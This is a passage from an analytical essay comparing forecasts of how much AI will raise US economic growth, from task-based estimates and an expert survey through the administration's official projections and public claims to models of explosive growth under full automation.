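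The consultancy Oxford Economics is also near the cautious end. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), in *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, expect generative AI to make the US economy 3.5 per cent more productive over the next decade and 4.5 per cent in the long run. That adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth at first and very little afterwards, because they assume firms in most advanced economies will have adopted AI in 80 per cent of its possible uses by 2040. Faster adoption mainly brings the gains forward, raising world growth in the 2030s from 2.4 to nearly 3 per cent a year before it falls back.

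| Estimate | Extra growth (points a year) | What it measures | Main difference from Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, for comparison | 0.07 | TFP, ten years | |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 (range 0.3–3.0) | Labour productivity, ten years from when half of firms adopt | 25% of work exposed, with no test of whether automation pays; gains from studies of firms |
| Aghion and Bunel, by history | 0.8–1.3 | Productivity, next decade | No task inputs; assumes AI matches earlier technologies |
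| Aghion and colleagues, by task formula | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | Productivity, next decade | Larger inputs in the same formula |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and Britain | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity, ten years | Scenarios with wider exposure and faster adoption |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 65 US industries | Up to 0.9 | TFP, next decade | Separate gains for each industry |
| Anthropic, in *AI Economics* | 0.7–1.8 | Productivity growth | Savings on tasks people bring to Claude |
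| Santaniello and Moroz | 0.35 | Productivity, next decade | Adoption reaches 80% of possible uses by 2040 |

### What economists and AI experts forecast

All these estimates come from small teams that chose their own inputs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked many more people for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the survey with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026.

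The final sample had five groups: 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts". The team paid people to complete the survey, which took eight hours on average, but only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts it invited (3 per cent) finished. The team reweighted the economists by experience and region to correct for this, but only two of the 69 came from its list of especially well-known economists.

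Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

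An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how quickly people would adopt it. They gave each scenario a probability, then forecast fifteen measures for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario. These included GDP growth, TFP growth, labour force participation and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth. Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies, including retraining and a universal basic income. None raised the median economist's forecast of growth in 2030 by more than 0.3 points.

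On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 per cent, and the public gave it 18. The next table shows each group's median forecast of GDP growth, where 2030 means the average for 2025 to 2029 and 2050 means the average for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | 2030, overall (%) | 2050, overall (%) | 2030, rapid AI progress (%) | 2050, rapid AI progress (%) |
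|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent growth is about half a point higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029, which lie between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, though the White House budget office forecasts 2.8. It is close to the 2.4 per cent that US growth averaged over the previous five years. The economists also expect TFP growth to rise from about 1 per cent a year to 1.2 by 2030 and 1.5 by 2050. Karger and colleagues put the implied acceleration from AI at about half that of the late-1990s information technology boom by 2030 and about the same by 2050. These forecasts put the economists at the lower end of the middle position.

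Under rapid progress they forecast growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050, with a median range from 1 to 7 per cent. If growth followed their median forecasts, the economy in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger than in their overall forecast. They also expect labour force participation to fall from 62 per cent today to 55 per cent, with AI causing about half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs. Their most common explanation for why such capable AI would add so little was slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it.

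The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario do not fit together well. Their median forecasts for 2050 are TFP growth of 2.5 per cent and a labour share of 45 per cent. If capital kept pace with output, these would imply labour productivity growth of about 5.6 per cent (2.5 ÷ 0.45), but their median forecast for labour productivity growth is 4 per cent. At the implied rate, GDP would grow by more than 5 per cent a year even if hours worked fell slightly each year, which is close to the AI experts' forecast. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and capital might not keep pace. Still, the respondents may not have worked through how a falling labour share affects growth.

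### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, compares published forecasts and concludes that forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but have similar views on adoption and on how easily AI can replace human services. Karger and colleagues tested this and reached the opposite conclusion.

Their test divides the total variance in economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into two parts:

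total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divide each part into each forecaster's own stated uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. For growth in 2030, individual uncertainty makes up about 84 per cent of the total, disagreement about growth within a given scenario 16 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario will occur only 0.3 per cent. The pattern for 2050 is similar. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2 per cent to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that share is forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

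The finding is sound for these respondents, but it does not show that AI's progress matters little to the wider dispute. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 per cent, and they typically expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in 2030. Moving from 7 to 20 per cent changes such a forecast by only about 0.13 points. The same move would change the forecast by more than three points for someone who expected growth of 30 per cent in the rapid scenario. Disagreement about AI's progress makes little difference to the survey's forecasts because most of the economists agree that even very capable AI would have modest effects.

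The 2050 result is also hard to interpret because the scenarios stop at 2030, so respondents who disagree only about AI's progress after 2030 would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, that the historical data on the survey screen may have pulled forecasts towards past values, and that the sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

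### A one-time shock and a technology that keeps improving

Cunningham's other criticism is of the middle position itself. Many forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock. They estimate the gain from a fixed set of abilities and spread it over about ten years. This approach is hard to reconcile with an expectation of human-level AI soon, because AI would keep becoming able to automate new tasks while firms were still adopting it for the old ones.

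Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman set AI's limit at difficulty 4 in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Their estimate also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs in which they are nearly as productive. If AI could do those jobs too, and more cheaply, the method would stop working, because output would depend mainly on how fast companies could add computers and robots. Using a larger exposure figure would not capture that change. Goldman's economists acknowledge this in their 2025 forecast, where they list artificial general intelligence as a risk that could make human input in knowledge work redundant and greatly accelerate productivity. They had earlier called such predictions "very premature", so their forecast is consistent with their view of AI, but someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 could not consistently use the same numbers.

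The forecasts by the survey's economists are harder to assess, because they are for a world in which that AI exists. Their forecast of 3.3 per cent for 2030 is little guide to its effects, because it averages the years before the rapid scenario is complete. But by 2045 to 2049, such AI would have existed for at least 15 years. If adoption took as long as it did for electric motors and personal computers, the boom would be starting or under way, so slow adoption can explain only part of a forecast as low as 3.5 per cent. Growth might also surge in the 2030s and fade by 2045, as it does in the fast-adoption scenario of Santaniello and Moroz, and a survey that asks about only two five-year periods would not capture that surge.

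A lasting effect on growth can also be modest. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) bases its low case for AI on earlier information technology. In that case, annual growth in GDP per person settles at about 2.1 per cent in the second half of the century, instead of slowing to 1.8 per cent by 2100. In the high case, modelled on an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 per cent.

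If AI remains a tool for part of most jobs, a reasonable forecast is that it will add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to annual growth for a decade. Adding 1.5 points would require nearly everything to go well. If AI can do most human work, neither the task estimates nor the comparison with electricity justifies a limit of 1.5 points. Anyone who then expects growth of only 3 or 4 per cent needs a separate reason, such as that only people can do some essential work, or that the necessary energy and equipment will take decades to build.

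## The view that investment, energy and AI can bring growth of 3 to 20 per cent

The Trump administration and several business leaders expect faster growth than most economists do, and some predict rates that the United States has never sustained. Only two of their figures are official projections, one of 3 per cent a year up to 2036 and an earlier one of about 4 per cent a year up to 2028. The higher figures, up to President Donald Trump's 20 per cent, come from interviews and public remarks, mostly without a published calculation.

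### The official projections

The 3 per cent forecast appears in the 2026 Economic Report of the President and is the basis for the president's budget. The Council of Economic Advisers, which writes the Report, forecasts growth of 3.5 per cent in 2026, about 3.1 per cent a year for the rest of the decade and 2.9 per cent a year from 2031. This requires productivity growth of 2.9 per cent a year, which the council expects to come from AI, deregulation and tax cuts. Population growth is slow partly because of the administration's immigration policy, for which the council cut the rate by 0.4 percentage points in 2026 and by smaller amounts in the next three years.

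The forecast uses data up to early November 2025, and growth in 2026 has so far fallen short of it. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter and 1.5 per cent in the second, according to The Independent's *Trump claims US economy could grow at 20%* (2026). To reach 3.5 per cent for the year, it would need annualised growth of about 5.2 per cent in the second half. Two weak quarters are poor evidence about the next decade, but other forecasters also doubt the longer path. Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* finds that path well above even the most optimistic forecast in the *Wall Street Journal*'s April survey. The path also exceeds the upper band of the blog's own statistical model, though that model extends the relationship between GDP and population from 1996 to 2025, so it could not predict a break caused by AI.

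The council's earlier projection was higher. Before Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, the council published charts implying growth of about 4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2028 and 2 per cent a year afterwards. CRFB, a budget watchdog group, estimated those rates in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* by measuring the charts by hand, so they are approximate. Even this projection was for a higher level of GDP, not permanently faster growth. To average 4 per cent up to the end of 2028, the economy would have to grow by about 5.3 per cent a year from mid-2026. The administration has since lowered its expectations. GDP for 2028 is 5 per cent higher in the council's charts than in the later budget.

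### The case for 3 per cent

The administration argues that taxes, rules and expensive energy have held back investment, and that removing these obstacles will raise productivity just as AI becomes widely useful. The Report quantifies the effects of taxes, rules and energy, but not of AI.

Its main tax measure is full expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of a machine from its taxable profits in the year of purchase. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), the Report's chapter on taxes, gives the example of a company that pays 25.3 per cent in federal and state tax. For this company, a dollar of deductions spread over several years is worth only as much as 85 cents deducted today. Allowing the full dollar at once cuts the cost of using equipment by about 4.8 per cent. The council assumes that investment rises by the same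 percentage, which makes GDP 0.18 per cent larger in the long run.

Permanent full expensing raises GDP by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent after ten years when research spending and unincorporated businesses are included. All the law's business provisions together raise it by 0.7 to 1.0 per cent, or at most 0.1 percentage points a year. The council gets a larger total, 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year, by adding the effects that lower household taxes have on work and spending.

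That total is measured against a scenario in which the 2017 tax cuts expired. The council estimates that their expiry would have left GDP about 4 per cent lower after four years, so most of the gain it claims for that period is an avoided loss. The gain also shrinks from 4.6 to 4.9 per cent of GDP after four years to 2.4 to 2.7 per cent after ten, so growth in the last six years would be about 0.35 percentage points a year slower than if the tax cuts had expired.

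The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) estimates that repealing rules issued under President Joe Biden would add 0.29 to 0.78 percentage points to annual growth for 20 years. The lower figure uses the agencies' own estimate of the rules' lifetime cost, $1.8 trillion. The higher figure uses about $5 trillion, based on work by the economist Casey Mulligan, who found that agencies leave out many costs. Both rest on the assumption that the rules bring no market benefits, which the chapter describes as "surely violated in practice".

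The conversion from dollars into growth looks like a bigger problem. Both figures match the result of dividing the lifetime cost by a single year's GDP of about $30 trillion and spreading it over 20 years. But a lifetime cost is a total for many years. If the rules would have lasted 20 years, repealing them would save roughly $90 billion to $170 billion a year on the lower estimate, depending on the discount rate. That is 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of GDP. Raising the level of GDP by that much would add at most 0.03 percentage points to annual growth over the period. The higher estimate would add less than 0.1 points.

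The council notes that its calculation leaves out the effect of deregulation on TFP. It cites Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), who estimated that the build-up of federal rules slowed US growth by 0.8 percentage points a year from 1980 to 2012. If they are right, deregulation could matter much more than its direct savings suggest. But stopping the growth of all federal rules for three decades is a far bigger change than repealing one president's rules.

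The council estimates that energy policy, apart from deregulation, would add 0.03 to 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Taken at face value, its estimates for tax cuts, deregulation and energy together add 0.5 to 1.2 points. CBO expects long-run growth of 1.8 per cent, so the total would be 2.3 to 3.0 per cent, and AI would have to add at most 0.7 points to reach 3 per cent. Many economists in the middle group expect that much from AI, so the official forecast is not absurd given the administration's own numbers.

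Two corrections make growth of 3 per cent harder to reach. CBO's latest forecast already includes the tax law, so adding the law's effect counts it twice, and the direct savings from deregulation are probably below 0.1 percentage points. AI and any wider gains from deregulation would then have to add about one percentage point a year together. That is possible, but it leaves little room for smaller gains than expected or for other policies that slow growth. The Peterson Institute, a think tank, estimates that tariffs alone took about 0.2 percentage points off growth in 2025, as reported in Al Majalla's *How much is Donald Trump costing America’s economy?*.

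### The council's paper on AI

The Report's chapter on AI, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no growth forecast of its own. It reuses most of the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January paper on whether AI will pull leading countries ahead of the rest, as the Industrial Revolution did. The Council compares investment, performance and adoption across countries, and argues that the United States leads in all three. The paper also includes nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP, which range from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

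Eight of the nine estimates are of level effects. The largest is from Aldasoro and colleagues (2024), who estimate in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements that AI could make US GDP 20 to 45 per cent larger after ten years if it affects every industry. Alonso and colleagues (2022) give a wide range because the gain depends on whether AI replaces mainly skilled or unskilled workers. Goldman Sachs and the consultancies McKinsey and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) estimate effects on the world economy.

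The ninth estimate, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), is that the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year if machines could do everything people do. At that rate it would be 41 times its original size after ten years, whereas a total gain of 45 per cent over the ten years would make it 1.45 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

The last column below converts the level effects into extra growth a year, where the study gives a period.

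| Estimate | Effect on GDP in the council's table (%) | Period and region | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6 | 10 years, US | 0.1–0.2 |
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | 1.5 | 10 years, US | 0.15 |
| Oxford Economics, 2024 | 1.8–4 | 8 years, US | 0.2–0.5 |
| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1 | Long run, world | No period given |
| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5 | Long run, US | No period given |
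| Goldman Sachs | 7 | 10 years, world | 0.7 |
| PwC | 1–15 | 10 years, world | 0.1–1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45 | 10 years, US | 1.8–3.8 |
| Hanson | 45 or more each year | World | Already a yearly rate |

A note under the table in the January paper says that Hanson's figure is different, but the text still gives a single range from 1 to more than 45 per cent. When the council reprinted the table in April, it replaced Hanson's number with "See note".

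The council also argues that AI investment increased GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". It does not rule them out, because Acemoglu and Arnon estimate how much more the economy can produce once firms use AI, whereas the 1.3 per cent comes from spending on building it. Spending on that scale shows that investors expect large returns, but it would have counted towards GDP even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

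### What Hassett, Trump, Musk and Clark said

Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, gave the most detailed argument for growth above 4 per cent. In spring 2026, he said in Fox News' *White House economist projects GDP growth could top 5%* that growth could be "north of four, north of five, north of even six" per cent because the stock of capital was growing by 5 to 8 per cent a year. He said that dividing this capital growth by three gives its effect on GDP.

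Hassett's rule is ordinary growth accounting with a capital share of one third, and it gives 1.7 to 2.7 points of growth from capital. TFP growth of 1 per cent and hours growth of 0.3 per cent would add another 1.2 points, bringing GDP growth to between 2.9 and 3.9 per cent. TFP would have to grow by at least 3 per cent a year for GDP growth to reach 6 per cent, and he gave no reason to expect that.

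Hassett also said that growth was 2 per cent and not 4 or 5 because companies had imported so much equipment for new factories. But when a firm imports a machine, the national accounts add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. The Council of Economic Advisers makes the same point in its review of 2025. New factories will raise output once they are running, as Hassett says. But business spending on structures fell by 5.7 per cent over 2025, with data centres a notable exception.

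Trump's numbers are much higher. "We should be at 12 percent and 13 percent GDP," he said in the summer (Grabien, *Trump*), and around the start of September he suggested 14, 15, 16 or even 20 per cent (The Independent). He argued that growth does not cause inflation and that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stifles growth by raising interest rates when the economy does well. Hassett argues more carefully that growth from extra supply does not push up prices the way government cheques and printed money do (Daily Caller News Foundation).

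Low interest rates can raise output while workers and factories are idle, but unemployment was only 4.4 per cent at the end of 2025. Giving every unemployed person a job would raise output only once, by about 3 per cent. Since 1947 the economy has grown at an annual rate of 20 per cent or more in only one quarter, the third of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic shutdowns. According to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of a cabinet meeting, Trump cited an early estimate in January of 5.4 per cent growth for the last quarter of 2025. The economy grew at a rate of 0.5 per cent that quarter.

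Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in September that AI could double US growth to 4 per cent in 2027, "maybe even more". The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) noted that he gave no basis for the figure. AI would have to add about two percentage points to growth in a single year, and the highest forecast among Federal Reserve officials for 2027 is 2.9 per cent. Musk also said that AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 per cent, but this is a total increase rather than an annual growth rate, and he did not say when it would happen.

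Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", meaning extremely rapid progress in AI. He called the prospect outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The number matches the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic published in September, in which GDP is $44.4 trillion, 32.4 per cent above what it would be without AI, as Mathrubhumi reported.

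Those two figures imply GDP of about $33.5 trillion in 2030 without AI. US GDP is about $30 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). Growth of 2 per cent with 2 per cent inflation would take it past $35 trillion by 2030. Anthropic's baseline therefore appears to exclude inflation, and Clark's figure is almost certainly real GDP. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, reaching $44 trillion requires real growth of about 9 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030.

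Growth is slower in Anthropic's other scenarios. In the modest one, AI does 4 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6 per cent larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), which implies growth of about 2.4 per cent a year. In the middle one, AI does half of all knowledge work, GDP is 8.3 per cent larger and growth is about 4 per cent.

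The company does not say which is most likely. Clark told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that he expects very fast technical progress but slower adoption. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 per cent. His $44 trillion figure describes what would follow from an extreme assumption, not what he expects.

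| Source | Real growth (% a year) | Period | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Report of the President | 3.0 | 2025–2036 | Official forecast |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2025 | About 4, then 2 | 2025–2028, then later years | Official projection, read from charts |
| Hassett | Above 4, 5 or 6 | Not given | Interview, with a rough calculation |
| Trump | 12–20 | Not given | Remarks |
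| Musk | About 4 or more | 2027 | Social media post |
| Clark | About 9 | 2026–2030 | Extreme scenario |

### How much investment faster growth would need

Hassett's argument can be tested by asking how much the country would have to invest if extra capital did the work. Suppose TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and hours by 0.3 per cent, with a capital share of 0.4. For GDP to grow by 6 per cent, capital must grow by:

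(6 − 1 − 0.6 × 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 12 per cent a year

The US capital stock, including houses and roads, is worth roughly three times GDP, and about 5 per cent of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Gross investment has to cover both replacement and growth:

gross investment ÷ GDP = 3 × (12% + 5%) = 51 per cent

The country invests a little over a fifth of GDP, counting public and private investment. For growth of 2 per cent, the same formula gives investment of 21 per cent of GDP, so the assumptions fit the present economy reasonably well.

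The required share would also keep rising, so the next table shows it at the start and after ten years.

| GDP growth (% a year) | Capital growth needed (%) | Investment needed at first (% of GDP) | After ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 36 | 48 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 44 | 67 |
| 6 | 12.1 | 51 | 89 |
| 12 | 27 | 96 | Over 100 |
| 20 | 47 | 156 | Over 100 |

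Growth of 12 per cent would leave almost nothing to consume in the first year, and 20 per cent would require investment greater than GDP. Even 4 per cent would require investment to rise immediately by about 15 per cent of GDP. Americans would have to consume much less or borrow heavily abroad. At the end of 2025, households were saving only 4 per cent of their disposable income.

The administration's policies are tiny by comparison. The council expects the tax law to raise investment by 5 to 8 per cent over ten years, which would take total investment from about 21 to at most 23 per cent of GDP. After ten years of growth at 6 per cent, the economy would be 47 per cent larger than if it had grown at 2 per cent, a gain roughly 50 to 70 times what the council expects from the law's business provisions. In its January paper, the council says that rich countries grow mainly through TFP because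 they already have a lot of capital.

### The defenders' replies

Supporters can point to announced investment, though many of the projects will take years. Trump claimed in November 2025 to have attracted almost $18 trillion of investment in nine months (Fox News). That would be 60 per cent of a year's GDP, enough for 6 per cent growth if firms spent it all within a year. But his total is a sum of announcements, and business investment actually grew by 5.5 per cent over 2025.

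The New York Sun's *Trump Is All About Growth*, an opinion piece, credits full expensing with a boom in equipment investment. This investment grew by 9.5 per cent over 2025, but computers and communications gear accounted for nearly all the increase. Full expensing also covers other machinery, so demand for AI explains the increase better than the tax change does.

The administration also points to its record. Growth after the 2017 tax cuts beat the forecasts that CBO and the Federal Reserve had made before them, which is a fair reason not to treat CBO's 1.8 per cent as a limit. But the record is weak evidence for growth of 4 or 6 per cent, because growth from 2017 to 2019 averaged less than 3 per cent.

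A stronger reply is that new equipment brings better technology, so TFP growth would not stay at 1 per cent. If TFP grew fast enough that capital only had to grow as fast as output, 6 per cent growth would require investment of 33 per cent of GDP, which is high but imaginable. But TFP would have to grow by 3.4 per cent a year, so productivity would contribute more to growth than investment would.

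The best objection to the calculation is that computers and robots could replace workers, so that each addition to the capital stock would raise output by more. With a capital share of 0.6, growth of 6 per cent would require the capital stock to grow by 8 per cent a year and investment to be about 39 per cent of GDP. If machines did all the work, investment of 30 per cent of GDP would be enough. The administration cannot use this argument to defend its forecast, because the forecast has unemployment at 3.7 per cent and a stable working week to 2036.

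## The view that full automation would bring growth of 30 per cent or more

Some economists and AI researchers argue that growth would become explosive, reaching 30 per cent a year or more, if machines could replace people cheaply enough in all or nearly all work. Their claim is about such machines, not today's AI.

In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, machines are at first so expensive that they do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 40 per cent or more, close to the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely explosive growth is this century if AI becomes advanced enough. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey,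 *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, covers models whose results range from moderate acceleration to growth that rises without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on all three and weighs three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections.

### Workers that can be built

Investment booms normally fade because a country can add machines much faster than it can add workers. If machines could do all the work, new machines would supply labour as well as equipment, and output would rise in proportion to capital.

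Each year the capital stock gains whatever the country saves and invests, and loses whatever wears out. Dividing both by the size of the stock gives the growth rate of capital. Because output now rises in step with capital, this is also the growth rate of the economy:

growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Suppose the country saves 25 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. US capital is worth about three times GDP, so there is about 33 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital. At that ratio, growth would be 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 per cent, which is hardly faster than today. If each dollar of capital produced $1.50 of output a year, growth would be 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.05, or about 32 per cent. Growth would stay at that rate as long as the ratio held, even if technology stopped improving.

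The ratio depends mainly on what it costs to build and run a machine that does one person's work. The illustrative figures in the table below are for a US economy that starts with GDP of $30 trillion, capital of $90 trillion, 165 million workers and a labour share of 0.6. Machines then replace the workers, and capital is divided between machine workers and other equipment to maximise output.

| Cost of a machine worker ($) | Yearly output per dollar of capital ($) | Growth (% a year) |
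|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.97 | 19 |
| 15,000 | 1.47 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 2.84 | 66 |

Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation with slightly different inputs and find that growth passes 30 per cent if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. That limit is about $15,000 if the saving rate is 20 per cent and about $40,000 if it is 40 per cent, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

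To estimate the actual cost, they start from a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, right at their limit. But the brain might perform ten times as many calculations, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and lower growth in the table from 32 to 4 per cent. They expect hardware to become cheap enough eventually even so. If prices keep halving every two and a half years, a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years, although a rush to buy chips for millions of machine workers could push prices up.

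Computers also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If machine workers lost a quarter of their value each year, average depreciation in the table would be 17 per cent, and a $15,000 machine would support growth of about 20 per cent. The machine's cost would have to fall to about $10,000 for growth to reach 30 per cent.

Physical work is a bigger difficulty, because a computer can't lay bricks or turn a patient in bed. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their estimate, but put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000. If half of all jobs needed a robot at that price, the average machine worker would cost $65,000 and growth would be about 10 per cent, which is extraordinary but well short of explosive. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, and a machine that works day and night can replace more than one person. Even so, a forecast of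 30 per cent growth depends on robots becoming cheap as well as on AI becoming clever.

Another objection is that more workers do not necessarily make anyone richer. Doubling the population might double output while leaving income per person unchanged, whereas doubling the workforce with machines would require producing twice as much for the same number of human customers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI did not also speed up research. They reply that output could rise enormously without any new products, since most people live far below the standard of the richest people in their own country.

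### A model of the whole process

Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a model that follows the transition to full automation year by year. In this model, described in *GATE* (2025), the economy invests in chips and in research on better chips and algorithms. These investments give AI more computing power, which raises the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" doing them. Output rises, and part of the gain pays for more AI. But expanding faster costs more per unit, and tasks that still need people hold back output until AI can do them too.

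The model can produce growth of about 30 per cent a year, the figure that *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists for it. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, as the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* pointed out. No forecaster cited so far expects growth close to that, and AI investment has already fallen short of the model's path. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

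Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI. Another possible explanation is that the model assumes a single planner who makes all the investment decisions, knows in advance that AI will automate everything, and counts every benefit of research, including those that would go to a company's rivals. Real investors have none of these advantages. The model has optional settings that make the planner uncertain or reduce the benefits it counts. However, the *Epoch impact report 2025* says that explosive growth can still occur under uncertainty about how much work AI can automate, with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI.

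Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI replace all labour without robots, which makes its projected growth too fast. The model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes its projected growth too slow. GATE is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but its dates shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

### Machines that do research

AI could also raise growth by doing research. Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation like this:

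TFP growth = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of TFP)^φ

The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

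For TFP growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. Research effort must therefore grow φ ÷ λ times as fast as TFP. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom and his co-authors of λ ÷ φ = 0.32 for the US economy, so TFP growth of 1 per cent a year needs research effort to grow by about 3 per cent a year. Human research effort cannot keep growing at that rate forever, because the country would run out of people.

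Machine researchers would remove that limit. If output rose by 1 per cent, the country could afford 1 per cent more research effort and 1 per cent more machines of every other kind. The additional research would eventually raise TFP by 0.32 per cent. The additional machines would raise output by d per cent, where d equals one if doubling all the machines doubles output. The original 1 per cent gain would then lead to a further gain of 1.32 per cent, that gain to a larger one, and growth would keep accelerating. The condition for this is:

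λ ÷ φ + d > 1

With λ ÷ φ at 0.32, growth would accelerate as long as d exceeded 0.68. It would therefore accelerate even if a shortage of land or minerals meant that doubling every machine raised output by only about 60 per cent. The objection that ideas are becoming harder to find is weaker than it seems, because machines would increase research effort as well as production.

Davidson thinks something similar happened before about 1900, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. Higher output could feed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth therefore accelerated until families in richer countries began having fewer children, so that higher output no longer brought more researchers. This account fits the broad pattern, but estimates of ancient output are unreliable, and some economists think laws and political institutions mattered more than population.

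The equation shows that growth would accelerate, but not that it would do so quickly. A rough simulation with the saving and depreciation rates used above assumes that machines do all the work, that a dollar of capital still produces only 33 cents a year, and that research effort starts from today's level and grows with output. Growth starts at 4 to 5 per cent and takes 30 to 60 years to reach 30 per cent, depending on how fast research responds to effort. Cheap machine workers would shorten this period by raising growth at the start and suddenly adding many researchers.

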